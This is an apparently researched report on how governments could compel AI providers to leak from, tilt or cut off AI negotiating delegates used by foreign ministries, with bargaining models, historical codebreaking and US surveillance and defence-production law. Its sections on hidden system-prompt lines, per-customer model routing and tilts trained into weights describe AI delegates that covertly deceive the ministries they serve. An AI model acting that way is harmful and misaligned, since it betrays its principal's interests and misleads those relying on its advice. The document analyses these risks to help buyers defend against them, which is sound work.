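# State compulsion of AI providers to tilt negotiating delegates sold to other states

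## AI delegates and the governments behind their providers

An AI delegate is an AI system that negotiates for a party or advises it during a negotiation. Governments have begun to use AI to prepare for talks with other governments, and most of them depend on foreign firms for the most capable models. Those firms are subject to their own governments, which can issue them legal orders, pressure them or pay them. The worry about state compulsion is that such a government will use its influence over a firm to make a delegate work against the foreign state that relies on it.

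Suppose a small island state is negotiating fishing rights with a large neighbour. The island has four officials working on the deal and the neighbour has sixty. To compensate, the island's ministry rents an AI system that reads the draft texts, estimates what the neighbour will pay and suggests counter-offers. It chooses the best one available, which comes from a company in the neighbour's capital. Another country's fleet has already offered $40 million a year, so the officials will sign for anything above that. They have told the system this figure because it could not advise them properly without it.

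The island state is the principal, the state or other party for which the delegate acts. The company is the provider, the firm that builds, hosts or updates the delegate. The neighbour is the home state, whose law and pressure the provider is subject to. In this example the home state is also negotiating against the buyer, which is the worst arrangement for the buyer, but a third country with a stake in the outcome could do similar damage.

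Three things must happen for a provider's home state to tilt a deal through a delegate. The state must get the provider to act. The provider must then read what the delegate handles, change how it behaves, or shut it off. Finally, that action must alter what the principal knows, believes or is able to do. Any of these steps can fail. The provider may refuse or go to court, a ministry may run the model on its own machines, out of the provider's sight, and a minister may ignore the delegate's advice.

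Small states have good reason to take the risk. The Indian commentator Mohan, in *AI is changing national security bureaucracy*, suggested that a five-person delegation with a "sovereign AI stack" might match the analysis and drafting of a 50-person mission. But this depends on the AI being sovereign, a demanding condition that the island state in the example does not meet.

### Leak, tilt and withdrawal

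A leak occurs when the principal's instructions, limits or plans are passed to the home state. In the fishing talks, the neighbour learns of the $40 million and offers $41 million, even though the delegate's advice remains sound. The home state needs only a copy of what passes through the provider's servers, so a legal power to demand information is enough. The buyer can protect itself by keeping its secrets from the provider, either by running the model in-house or by never entering the figure.

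A tilt is a change that makes the delegate's advice or concessions favour the home state over the principal. The delegate might tell the officials that the neighbour will never go above $45 million when its real ceiling is $80 million, or draft a quota clause with a loophole that helps the home state. A government cannot obtain a tilt with only a power to demand records, because someone at the firm has to alter the product, deliver the altered version to the right customer and keep quiet about it. The home state therefore needs either a power to compel engineering work or a willing firm. Hosting the delegate in-house is a poor defence, because the tilt may already be in the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) when they arrive. The buyer has to test the delegate, compare its advice with another delegate's, or keep enough staff who understand fisheries.

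Withdrawal means cutting off or degrading the delegate, or threatening to. The home state needs only the power to forbid the provider from serving the buyer, and export control law contains many such powers. A ministry that relied on a delegate instead of hiring staff would be short-handed if it lost the delegate in the last week of talks. The threat alone can also be useful to the home state, whereas a leak is much less useful once the principal learns of it and changes its plans. A buyer can reduce the risk by keeping a spare delegate or by using an open-weight model, whose published weights let the buyer keep running it on its own machines after relations sour.

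A defence against one of these risks can worsen another or leave it in place. If a ministry asks a second foreign provider to check the first, it reveals its negotiating limits to firms in two foreign states. Downloading an open-weight model removes most of the risk of leaks and withdrawal of service, but the ministry still has to trust whoever trained the model.

Older work on economic coercion covers part of this problem. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) apply an idea from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a study of how far countries can free themselves from foreign AI. A state that controls the hub of a global network, such as the system banks use for payment messages, can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch the traffic, which they call the panopticon effect. The first covers withdrawal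 and the second covers leaks. Tilt fits neither, because it works through the advice a delegate gives about what to concede, which a payment network does not provide. The buyer of a delegate therefore faces a risk that the buyer of a pipe or a cable does not.

### What governments use AI for now

Most of the reported use is in preparation for talks. In November 2026, Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's envoy for investment and economic cooperation, said that a negotiator can load material into a model and ask what a future diplomatic agreement might look like, then ask how the document could better reflect and argue Russia's position, according to Vedomosti's *Дмитриев* (2026). He added that people must always check the answers, and he stressed that Russia has its own models for the purpose. Dmitriev is one of the Kremlin's main channels to American negotiators, but Gândul's *Emisarul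 de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială* notes that he spoke in general terms and did not say whether he had used AI in the talks on Ukraine.

Germany has been more systematic. In 2021 its government decided to set up data labs in its federal ministries, 16 in all, and the Foreign Office's lab now works mainly on AI tools. Raphael Leuner, a data scientist there, told a panel in Delhi in February 2026 that the ministry uses AI to analyse documents and support negotiations. According to Digital Watch's *AI Algorithms and the Future of Global Diplomacy* (2026), he described modern diplomacy as "digging through huge piles of documents" to work out where other countries stand and which companies and campaign groups have influenced them. A colleague from the lab listed negotiation tools for conferences such as the UN climate summits among its current projects,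 according to Digital Watch's *Networking Session #26 Transforming Diplomacy for a Shared Tomorrow*.

According to Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*, the US State Department has trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI over two years and runs an internal system, StateChat, across the department. Belfer Center's *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, a report urging the department to go further, lists simulating negotiation scenarios among AI's uses for diplomats and predicts that, in the short term, AI will remain a tool they use.

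The evidence on trade talks is thinner. Despite its headline, TechInformed's undated news item *UK mulls post-Brexit bots to negotiate free trade deals* reports only that British officials were assessing a tool to pick out topics and trends in the texts of trade agreements. Some of the broader claims also need care. Mint's opinion column *Singapore’s top diplomat has been talking about the uses of AI* claims that governments across the globe already use AI to model negotiating scenarios and find areas of compromise, but the examples that follow are more modest, such as the State Department translating and summarising documents.

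None of these accounts describes a system that makes or accepts offers on a state's behalf. Today's delegates are advisers, and they mostly help negotiators prepare before talks begin. A provider could still leak or tilt a great deal, because preparation is when a ministry writes down its limits and decides what it thinks the other side wants.

Singapore provides an example of this exposure. In *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Speech at AI Engineer Singapore*, Balakrishnan (2026), the country's foreign minister, described an assistant he assembled from freely available software. It searches his stored speeches and notes, and helps him with briefs, first drafts of speeches and parliamentary answers. It runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer; his has eight gigabytes of memory. But in the project description, *NanoClaw*, Balakrishnan (2026) calls the assistant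 "built on Anthropic's Claude". Claude is an American company's closed model and is too large to run on a Raspberry Pi.

The foreign minister says a leak would do him little harm. It would expose his phone number and some summaries of foreign policy that he had chosen himself, because he stores only what is already public. Losing access to the assistant would hurt him more, since he told his audience that he had "not dared to switch it off". An assistant that drafts a foreign minister's briefs is also well placed to tilt them, even if its source material is public.

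Under a comparable rule, the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (2025) does not allow its diplomats to use AI with classified information. For unclassified work it prefers Microsoft's Copilot Chat, although at that date no AI tool had passed its formal approval process. In a later disclosure, the ministry (2026) said that most of its data is held in New Zealand and Australia, and named its key cloud providers as Microsoft, Oracle, ServiceNow and SAP. SAP is German and the other three are American. A buyer therefore has to ask both where its data is held and which state its provider is based in.

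### Few home states to choose from

A state that does not want to depend on a particular government has few alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski divide the world into "producer states", in practice the United States and China, and "dependent states", which are all the others, to varying degrees. The two producers control about 90 per cent of the computing power that developers use to build and run frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models. The cost of keeping up with the frontier grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, so Woodward and Rogoyski think it unlikely that most countries could train such models at the leaders' pace. Balakrishnan concedes this for Singapore, which he expects to excel at deploying AI rather than developing the models.

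For now, any dependent state that wants a frontier delegate for negotiations with Washington or Beijing must therefore buy it from a firm in the country it is negotiating with or from one in that country's chief rival. The choice may depend on which government it objects to less. Australia, a close American ally, has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and Microsoft that support its plan for AI in the public service, according to a briefing released by the Australian Department of Finance. It is also expanding its own government platform, with an assistant called GovAI Chat. The German Foreign Office chose to work mainly with open-source technology, partly out of concern about dependence, but then faced the problem that many of the leading open models now come from China.

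A provider's nationality shows which government could compel it, but not how its model leans today. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) had four models vote on UN resolutions. The Chinese model was closest to France, and all four were furthest from the United States.

### Orders, pressure and ownership

A provider's home state can influence it in three ways. Legal orders are the easiest for outsiders to study because the statute behind an order is usually public, even when the order itself is secret. A buyer's lawyers can read the statute before the buyer signs the contract. The provider may have some right to contest the order.

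A government can pressure or pay a provider informally, without using a statute. It may be the provider's largest customer, or control a permit that the provider badly wants. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that several leading American developers have accepted government approval rights over who may buy their most advanced systems. They also describe an executive order of June 2026 that set up a standing government review of frontier models before release. A company that expects to seek approval every few months has an obvious interest in being helpful. The reports about approval rights do not establish that a company would betray a customer for this reason, but a buyer who studied only the statutes would miss this route.

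A government that secretly owns a provider does not need to persuade the firm's leaders to cooperate. The standard example is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that the American and West German intelligence services secretly owned. Its customers believed they were buying from a neutral country, but the risk they faced also depended on the United States and West Germany, which they could not have learned from studying Swiss law.

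Two of the three harms, withdrawal and leaks, have known precedents. In June 2026 a US export directive led Anthropic, the company behind the Singaporean minister's model, to disable its two most advanced models for users everywhere. Leaks through foreign-supplied equipment go back decades and include those from Crypto AG's customers, who learned of them only later. No government is publicly known to have ordered a provider to tilt a negotiating delegate.

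That absence is weak evidence of safety. States have used these systems in diplomacy for only a few years, so there has been little to tilt. An order of this kind would almost certainly be secret, and a successful tilt would look like ordinary bad advice or a hard bargain. A more reassuring explanation is that home states may have had little reason to order a tilt. A home state that can already read the principal's limits gains much of the same advantage with less work and fewer people knowing.

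## What a provider could change in a delegate, and what it costs the buyer

A ministry that rents a delegate sees the questions its officials type and the replies that come back. The provider runs nearly everything in between, so a home state that wanted a leak or a tilt would have to act there. Some parts of the system are much easier to use for this than others, and the size of the buyer's loss depends on which part is used.

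### Where the provider has control

Stored conversations are the easiest to exploit. The provider often keeps a copy of what officials type for a while, to trace faults or look for misuse. A contract can shorten that period or forbid storage, but the servers ordinarily still need the text in readable form to answer it, so the contract protects the ministry only as long as the provider honours it. These conversations can reveal more than a diplomatic cable. An official who asks whether to settle at 45 or hold out for 50 has disclosed that the ministry might accept 45. Copying the conversations does not change the delegate's replies, so the buyer cannot detect it by testing the delegate.

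Providers can also add instructions that the customer never sees. Most commercial systems place text called a system prompt before the customer's first question, usually for ordinary purposes such as setting the tone. A hidden line in that prompt could push the delegate to settle early. The provider would not have to retrain the model, could limit the change to one account and could delete it when the talks ended. Only a few employees would need to know about the change, though any of them might disclose it.

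Many products route requests to different models under the same name, for example to save money on easy questions. A provider could use the same routing to give one ministry a weaker model than it paid for. This would be a quiet form of withdrawal, because the advice would be honest but worse. The provider could also route that ministry's requests to a model altered for it, which would be a tilt.

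Updates undo much of the assurance a buyer gets from testing. A ministry may spend three months checking a delegate, and the provider may then replace the model the following week. Providers regularly do this to fix faults and add abilities, so a new version arouses no suspicion.

Changing the weights takes the most work, because the provider has to train the tilt into the model without making it worse at other things. If the altered model goes to every customer, many outsiders could also notice the tilt. But a tilt in the weights persists in every copy of the model unless tests for hidden objectives catch it.

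A buyer can close most of these routes by running frozen weights, meaning a copy of the model that nobody updates, on its own machines. If those machines have no connection to the provider, the provider cannot store conversations, insert instructions, switch models or push an update. Anything the provider trained into the weights remains, as does any flaw in the software that runs them if the provider supplied it. Even so, the provider will find a tilt harder to target. A firm that released a model in 2026 cannot know what a ministry will accept in 2028, so it would have to settle for a general lean, such as a preference for the home state's usual treaty wording, or for behaviour triggered by a particular country's name. In exchange for this protection, the ministry has to provide the staff and computers to run the model and accept that it will become outdated.

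### How two parties split a gain

Measuring the loss from bad advice requires a rule for how two parties divide a deal's value. The mathematician John Nash proposed the standard one in 1950.

Suppose two parties can reach a deal worth a total of T. If they fail, party 1 gets d1 and party 2 gets d2. These are their disagreement values, and neither party should accept less. A deal makes sense only if T is larger than d1 + d2, and the difference is the surplus they can divide.

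Nash listed conditions that a reasonable division should meet. It should leave nothing on the table. It should treat the parties alike if their positions are alike, and it should not depend on the units in which each party measures its gains. Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen anyway should not change the result. Only one rule satisfies all of this, which is to pick the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement values:

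(x1 − d1) × (x2 − d2), where x1 + x2 = T

Call the surplus S. If party 1 gains s, party 2 gains S − s, and the product s(S − s) is largest when s is half of S. Each party therefore receives its disagreement value plus half the surplus. For party 1 that comes to:

x1 = d1 + (T − d1 − d2)/2 = (T + d1 − d2)/2

Let T be 100, with a disagreement value of 30 for the principal and 20 for the home state it is negotiating with. The surplus is 50, and an equal split gives the principal 30 + 25 = 55 and the home state 20 + 25 = 45.

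### The price of each harm

| What happens | Principal gets | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The delegate works properly | 55 | 0 |
| Tilt: the delegate puts d1 at 20 instead of 30 | 50 | 5 |
| Full leak to a counterparty that can make a final offer | about 30 | about 25 |
| Withdrawal that cuts d1 from 30 to 10 | 45 | 10 |

With the tilt, the principal believes it has only 20 to fall back on and sees a surplus of 60. It settles for 20 + 30 = 50, and the home state, which knows the principal's fallback is worth more than 20, is happy to agree. Overstating the home state's disagreement value by 10 has the same effect, and a delegate that did both would leave the principal 10 worse off.

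The delegate can also lie about how much there is to share. In the fishing talks, if the neighbour has no significant alternative, the Nash price is $60 million, halfway between the other fleet's $40 million and the neighbour's true ceiling of $80 million. A delegate that claims the ceiling is $45 million lowers the price to $42.5 million, a loss of $17.5 million a year.

Overstating the principal's alternative can also do harm. If the delegate in the main example told the principal that its alternative was worth 85, the principal would see no possible deal and walk away with its actual alternative, worth 30. The home state would also lose 25, so it has no motive to arrange this when it is the counterparty, but a third country that wanted the talks to fail might have one.

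The Nash formula alone can't show the harm from a leak, because it assumes that both sides already know each other's disagreement values. A leak harms the principal only if it reveals a secret that the counterparty can use. Suppose the home state can make one final offer, which the principal must take or leave. If the home state has learned from a leak that the principal will accept anything above 30, it offers slightly more than 30 and keeps almost all of the surplus.

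Without the leak, the home state would have to guess. Suppose it thinks the principal's disagreement value is equally likely to be 30 or 50. An offer of 50 is sure to be accepted and leaves the home state with 50. An offer of 30 leaves it with 70 if the true value is 30 and only 20 if the talks collapse, an average of 45. It will therefore offer 50, so keeping the value secret is worth 20 to a principal whose true value is 30. If the home state cannot commit to its final offer, the principal can refuse and keep talking, and the leak is worth less.

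A withdrawal reduces d1 if the ministry also needs the delegate for its fallback plan. The island, for example, might depend on it to draft and manage the contract with the other fleet. With d1 at 10, the surplus grows to 70 and the principal gets 10 + 35 = 45. The threat alone is enough to cause this loss. If the talks fail and the provider cuts the service, the principal ends up with 10 instead of 30. If the ministry has kept staff who can manage the contract, d1 stays at 30 and the threat does not change the split.

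### Where the arithmetic fails

Real parties rarely have equal bargaining power. If party 1 captures a share *a* of the surplus instead of half, it gets d1 + a(T − d1 − d2). A small state that captures only a fifth gets 40 in the example. Understating its disagreement value by 10 now lowers its payoff by 8, and the withdrawal lowers it by 16, because most of a weak bargainer's payoff comes from its disagreement value. A full leak reduces it by only 10, because the state had little surplus to lose. Small states should therefore worry more about tilt and withdrawal, relative to leaks, than the main example suggests.

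Bargaining power depends partly on patience. In a model the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two parties take turns making offers, and each loses value with every delay. When offers follow each other quickly, party 1's share of the surplus is r2/(r1 + r2), where r1 and r2 are the rates at which the two parties lose value from delay. Equal rates give an even split. If a hidden instruction made the delegate bargain as though the principal lost value three times as fast as the other side, the principal's share would drop to a quarter, leaving it with 42.5 instead of 55.

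Models of this kind also give a reason to doubt the figure of 5 for a tilt. In them, what a party gets while talks drag on is separate from what it could get by walking out. An alternative that requires walking out often affects the price only if it is better than what the party would get by staying. Two equally patient parties with nothing coming in during the talks would split 100 evenly, so an alternative of 30 would be no threat, and understating it would not change the split. The figure of 5 fits best where both sides treat their alternatives as the starting point for a fair split.

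The formula also treats the gain as something the parties can divide like money, although a state may not regard any sum as compensation for a naval base. And it assumes that the principal acts on the delegate's number. If a minister gives that number only half the weight in her own estimate, an error of 10 becomes an error of 5 and the loss falls to 2.5.

### The Washington Naval Conference

The United States obtained this kind of leak at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 by breaking codes rather than using a supplier. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the conference by proposing that the main naval powers stop building battleships and scrap many of those they had, leaving the American, British and Japanese fleets in the ratio 10:10:6. Japan wanted a ratio of 10:7 with the United States. Naval officers in both countries thought the difference could shape, or even decide,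 a war between them.

On 28 November Tokyo cabled its delegation a list of positions in order of preference, which *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (Markle, 1985) reconstructs from the decoded messages. The delegates were to seek 10:7 and could fall back to 10:6.5. Below that, they could accept 10:6 if Japan kept its new battleship *Mutsu* and the powers reduced or froze their Pacific fortifications. They were to avoid Hughes's original plan if they could. Herbert Yardley's codebreaking bureau, with a staff of fourteen, had the message in English by 2 December, according to *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, a biographical article that warns it may be only 80 per cent true. Yardley later compared this kind of advantage to seeing an opponent's hole card in stud poker. Hughes kept pressing, and by 12 December Japan had accepted 10:6.

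But Japan did not end up on the bottom rung. It kept the *Mutsu*, and the United States and Britain agreed not to add to their fortifications in the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Hughes gave up little with the fortification pledge, because senators had already told the American delegation that Congress would not pay for the Navy's Pacific plans.

Historians disagree about how much the codebreaking mattered. Markle argues that it mostly confirmed what Hughes had already decided, since his position on the ratio hardly moved. By 23 November, before Tokyo sent the famous cable, Hughes's ambassador in Japan had also told him that there was no reason for great concessions. Ferris (2015), in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*, adds that the *New York Times* had guessed Japan's breaking point and that 10:6 might have emerged anyway, because Britain and the United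 States both demanded it from strong positions. According to Times Higher Education's *Gambler, thief and rotter, but no traitor*, Yardley's biographer David Kahn accepts that the newspaper had reported Japan's softening but still credits the decoded message with giving Hughes the nerve to hold out.

These views can be reconciled. A negotiator who only suspects that the other side will give way takes a risk by refusing to move, and certainty removes that risk. Ferris similarly calls communications intelligence "a tool, a balm, and an insurance policy". In the model's terms, the leak was worth only what knowing Japan's limit added to a good guess at it, which is much less than the full 25.

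The British case is more relevant to hosted delegates. British codebreakers read Japan's main codes throughout the 1920s but learned little at the Washington conference, because Tokyo sent its key instructions to its delegation over cables they could not tap. Ferris considers this a powerful argument for holding conferences in one's own capital. A home state that can obtain a provider's records does not need to tap cables or break codes. It could also get the records faster than Hughes got his material, which was between one day and two weeks old when it reached him.

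Better access still did not guarantee a better deal. At the Geneva naval conference of 1927, Britain could read all the major American and Japanese code systems, but the talks collapsed because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers, and intercepted messages could not create gains from a deal where there were none. At London in 1930, Britain read every other delegation's traffic and discovered that the Japanese navy was holding up a compromise. Britain then joined the Americans in pressing Tokyo, which according to Ferris only irritated the Japanese officials who were already working for the deal.

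### Experiments with AI agents of unequal strength

Hughes and his opponents were experienced and knew what they were giving up. A principal that relies on an AI delegate may be less able to recognize a bad result. The strongest evidence for this is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which the company secretly gave some of its employees a weaker model.

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each got a $100 budget and an AI agent, which haggled with the other agents without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees exchanged goods based on only one of the all-Opus runs, which produced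 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The mean price was about $20, so a weaker agent cost its owner roughly an eighth of the price. A broken folding bike went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did, to the same buyer. Yet participants rated deals by the two models as equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 means evenly balanced. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results of their Haiku run.

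The participants were volunteers trading household goods at their own employer, and a foreign ministry would study a treaty more closely than they studied their trades. But the participants could compare four sets of results, while a state that signs a fishing agreement never sees the one a better delegate would have obtained.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also supports the finding that stronger models get better terms. In its simulated consumer sales, larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen model did better than smaller ones both as buyers and as sellers. But the seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. With GPT-3.5 selling, changing the buyer's model moved the average price reduction by at most 2.6 per cent.

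The maker of a model can matter as much as its strength. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the likely demand for a product bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who did not. When models from the same firm played both sides, the buyer took 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. In matches between the firms' best models, changing which firm's model was the seller shifted the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. Alibaba's best model kept only 27 per cent of the gains when selling to the others, despite its high general ability.

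None of these firms is known to have intended such a lean. But a buyer who found its delegate conceding too much as a seller could not conclude that anyone had tampered with it, since an untouched model might behave the same way. The lowest tier of models in Liang and Xu's study also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle tier and none for the top. A provider that quietly moved a ministry to a cheap model could therefore cause it to accept a loss-making deal, unless the ministry checked each deal against its disagreement value.

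The two studies found different effects from instructions. Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect after controlling for those sellers' higher asking prices. Liang and Xu found that the patience they wrote into the prompts accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the split that their design could explain. The most likely explanation is that a vague request for toughness affects an agent less than a number for the cost of delay. Both sides in Liang and Xu's negotiations also knew each other's patience, whereas the home state would know about a hidden instruction and the principal would not. Their result suggests that a short line of text can shift a lot of value from one side to the other, but it does not measure the effect of a secret one.

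AI agents do not always bargain as Nash's formula predicts. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) gave AI buyers and sellers strong or weak alternatives and different degrees of time pressure. The models largely ignored their leverage, and tended to concede more when they were strong and less when they were weak. An agent like that would not lose 5 when someone understated its disagreement value by 10, because it hardly uses the number. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that its agents could mostly work out what the other side wanted but did not turn this into a plan for trading concessions over several rounds. An AI agent of this kind might waste leaked limits that the home state gave it, whereas a human negotiator would use them.

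A buyer who tests a delegate under only one set of conditions may also misjudge its strength. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) compared nine designs of negotiating agent in a simulated freight market. When carriers were scarce, an agent trained by trial and error beat the other eight at negotiating for carriers. When customers were scarce instead, it found a match in 16 per cent of cases, down from 62 per cent.

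### Whether tilting pays for the home state

Tilting may be worth the risk of a scandal even if the home state gains only 5 from each bargain, because governments bargain continually and a provider may serve dozens of them. Suppose the home state gains g from each bargain it tilts, and each tilted bargain has a chance q of exposing the practice. On average the state can tilt 1/q bargains, including the one that exposes the practice, so its expected total gain is g/q. With g = 5 and q = 0.02, it tilts an average of 50 bargains and gains an average of 250.

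The home state must weigh that against L, the loss of trust and sales when the secret comes out. Tilting is worthwhile if L is below 250. For a single bargain, the equivalent test is whether g exceeds q × L, the expected loss from running the risk once. A government that cares less about the future gets the same answer, because it discounts later gains and the eventual loss alike. The answer changes if the loss arrives long after the exposure, when the officials who gave the order have retired.

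Buyers can partly influence q. If testing and comparison with other delegates raised the chance of exposure to 10 per cent, the expected gain would fall to 50. The chance probably also rises with each tilt, because more people know about it and there is more advice that somebody might re-examine. A leak that gained 25 each time at the same 2 per cent risk would have an expected gain of 1,250. Its risk is probably lower, because copying information leaves nothing in the delegate's advice for the buyer to find.

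L is harder to estimate. The provider bears part of it by losing foreign customers, which gives it a commercial reason to resist. This part is smaller when customers have no other supplier, and most buyers of the most capable models have none. The home state bears the rest, which can include the loss of the agreement itself. The role of codebreaking at the Washington naval conference became public in 1930–31, along with the pressure that Britain and the United States had put on Tokyo in 1930. Ferris argues that the publicity discredited both naval treaties and the Japanese liberals who had signed them, and helped to push Japan towards the Pacific War. If he is right, the United States won a slightly better ratio in 1921 but helped to destroy the settlement that set it.

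The calculation also assumes that the home state would gain the same amount from tilting any bargain. Suppose L is 1,000 and q is still 0.02, so each tilt has an expected loss of 20. The home state should then leave alone the bargains in which it would gain 5 and tilt the rare one in which it would gain more than 20. A delegate may have given honest advice through years of fishing and customs talks because the home state had too little to gain from tilting them.

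## Orders under national security law

A home state's most direct way to make a provider tilt a bargain is a legal order. An order for disclosure makes the provider hand over information it already holds, which is enough for a leak. An order for technical help makes it do work that lets an agency obtain information, such as connecting the agency's equipment to a server. An order for alteration, which a tilt requires, makes it change what the product does for its user.

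Legislators wrote most of these laws with telephone companies, messaging services or factories in mind, and no court is publicly known to have applied one to a negotiating delegate. Any account of how they would apply is partly a guess, based on their wording and the few cases in which a company has resisted an order.

### Section 702 of FISA

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008, allows American intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States through the American companies that carry or store them. According to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), the agencies use this power on hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, and the government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the results.

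Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence tell a special court what kinds of intelligence they want and how they will choose targets. The court reviews the programme as a whole and does not approve individual targets. The government can then send a company a secret directive to provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" to collect a target's communications. The target is not told, but the company can challenge the directive in the same court.

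A foreign ministry that uses a hosted American delegate fits this scheme well. The Act counts information about a foreign power as foreign intelligence if it relates to the conduct of American foreign affairs, so another government's negotiating limits in talks with Washington would qualify. The companies the Act covers include those that offer the public computer storage or processing, which probably describes a firm that hosts a delegate.

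Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, after President Trump's choice of an acting intelligence director ended Democratic support for an extension. But Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that existing court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027. Companies still have to obey and risk a fine of $250,000 a day if they refuse.

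Some doubted that this would hold. Telephone carriers warned that they could not be expected to bear the legal liability once the law expired (Grayer, Kim and DeChalus, *FISA*, 2026). Senator Chuck Grassley predicted "high-stakes litigation" and perhaps a temporary halt to collection (Shutt, *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*). But Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, who wants the law reformed, told KIOS that the court has 30 days to resolve a challenge and would probably order compliance quickly, because it has reviewed the statute before.

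By late November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing for renewal before the new Congress sits, while Senator Ron Wyden and privacy groups were holding out for major reforms. Wyden and the groups most want a warrant requirement, which would protect Americans whose messages the programme picks up but not foreign ministries.

A permanent lapse of Section 702 would also change little. Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026), an opinion piece in favour of reform, notes that Titles I and III of FISA, which cover traditional wiretaps and physical searches, have no expiry date. They require an individual application to the court showing probable cause. That can be hard to meet for an ordinary foreigner, but the applicant has little to prove about a ministry because the Act defines a foreign government as a foreign power. Title I can also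 reach officials who have travelled to Washington for the talks, whereas Section 702 covers only targets abroad.

### The All Writs Act and the iPhone cases

The All Writs Act dates from 1789 and allows federal courts to issue the orders they need to make their other powers effective. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI relied on it to seek Apple's help with locked iPhones that agents already had permission to search.

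The best-known case followed a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove the limits on guessing the passcode to a shooter's iPhone. Apple objected, and the government dropped the case the next month, after an outside party found another way to unlock the phone. In a separate New York case, a magistrate judge refused to make Apple help unlock an iPhone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, quotes that judge's conclusion that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer".

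The San Bernardino order is the nearest American precedent for compelling a tilt. It would have required Apple to write a special version of its software for one device and sign it as genuine. A provider that sent one ministry's requests to an altered model would be doing something similar. But the FBI wanted to read the contents of a dead man's phone, not to mislead someone still using it. An order under the All Writs Act must also support an existing legal matter, such as a search warrant, and a fishing negotiation does not provide one.

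### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president broad power to direct private industry for national defence. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models without restrictions. In an analysis published the next day, Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued that the government's legal case grew weaker the further its demand moved from what the company already sold.

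The mildest demand is priority access. The Act allows the president to require that defence orders take priority over all others, so the government could get the same Claude that everyone else uses, ahead of other customers. Agencies regularly place such orders, including for software. Rozenshtein considers the power well established and raises no statutory or First Amendment objection.

The government could next demand the same product on new terms, meaning Claude without the contract clauses that prohibit its use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It could argue that the product has not changed, since the weights and abilities are the same. It could also cite the Act's allocation power, which lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service, and that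 it does not sell Claude without them to anyone. The regulations also allow a company to reject an order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language slightly favours the government, but the power is largely untested because the government has hardly used it since the Korean War.

The most extreme demand is that Anthropic retrain the model to remove its restrictions, which looks much more like an order for a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has argued that if Congress wanted to make companies supply things they do not ordinarily make, the Act should have said so clearly. Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, read the Act more broadly. By default, the regulations allow a company to reject an order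 for an item it does not supply. Under the major questions doctrine, courts have also grown sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers from ambiguous wording. In the government's favour, the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology, which could cover retraining.

Rozenshtein raises a First Amendment objection only to forced retraining. If training a model involves editorial choices, an order to remove its guardrails would make the company express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends, and whether it covers model training remains open.

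A tilt would go beyond even forced retraining. The Pentagon would have used a retrained Claude itself and known what it was getting, whereas a tilted delegate would go to a foreign ministry that had not agreed to the change. The government would have to argue that misleading this customer is a service it is buying for national defence. That would be hard to argue if the delegate were negotiating fishing quotas, and only somewhat easier if it were negotiating a naval treaty. The First Amendment objection would also be stronger, because the order would make a company deceive its own customer.

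The Act is better suited to the other two harms, withdrawal and leaks. If computing power is scarce, a large priority order could slow down or displace a foreign ministry's service, though export controls are a more direct way to withdraw it, as Anthropic's customers discovered in June 2026. The power most relevant to leaks is in Title VII, which lets the government gather information. President Biden used it to make AI companies report on their training, safety tests and weights, but demanding one customer's conversations would go much further. The Act no longer allows the government to seize a company's property. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

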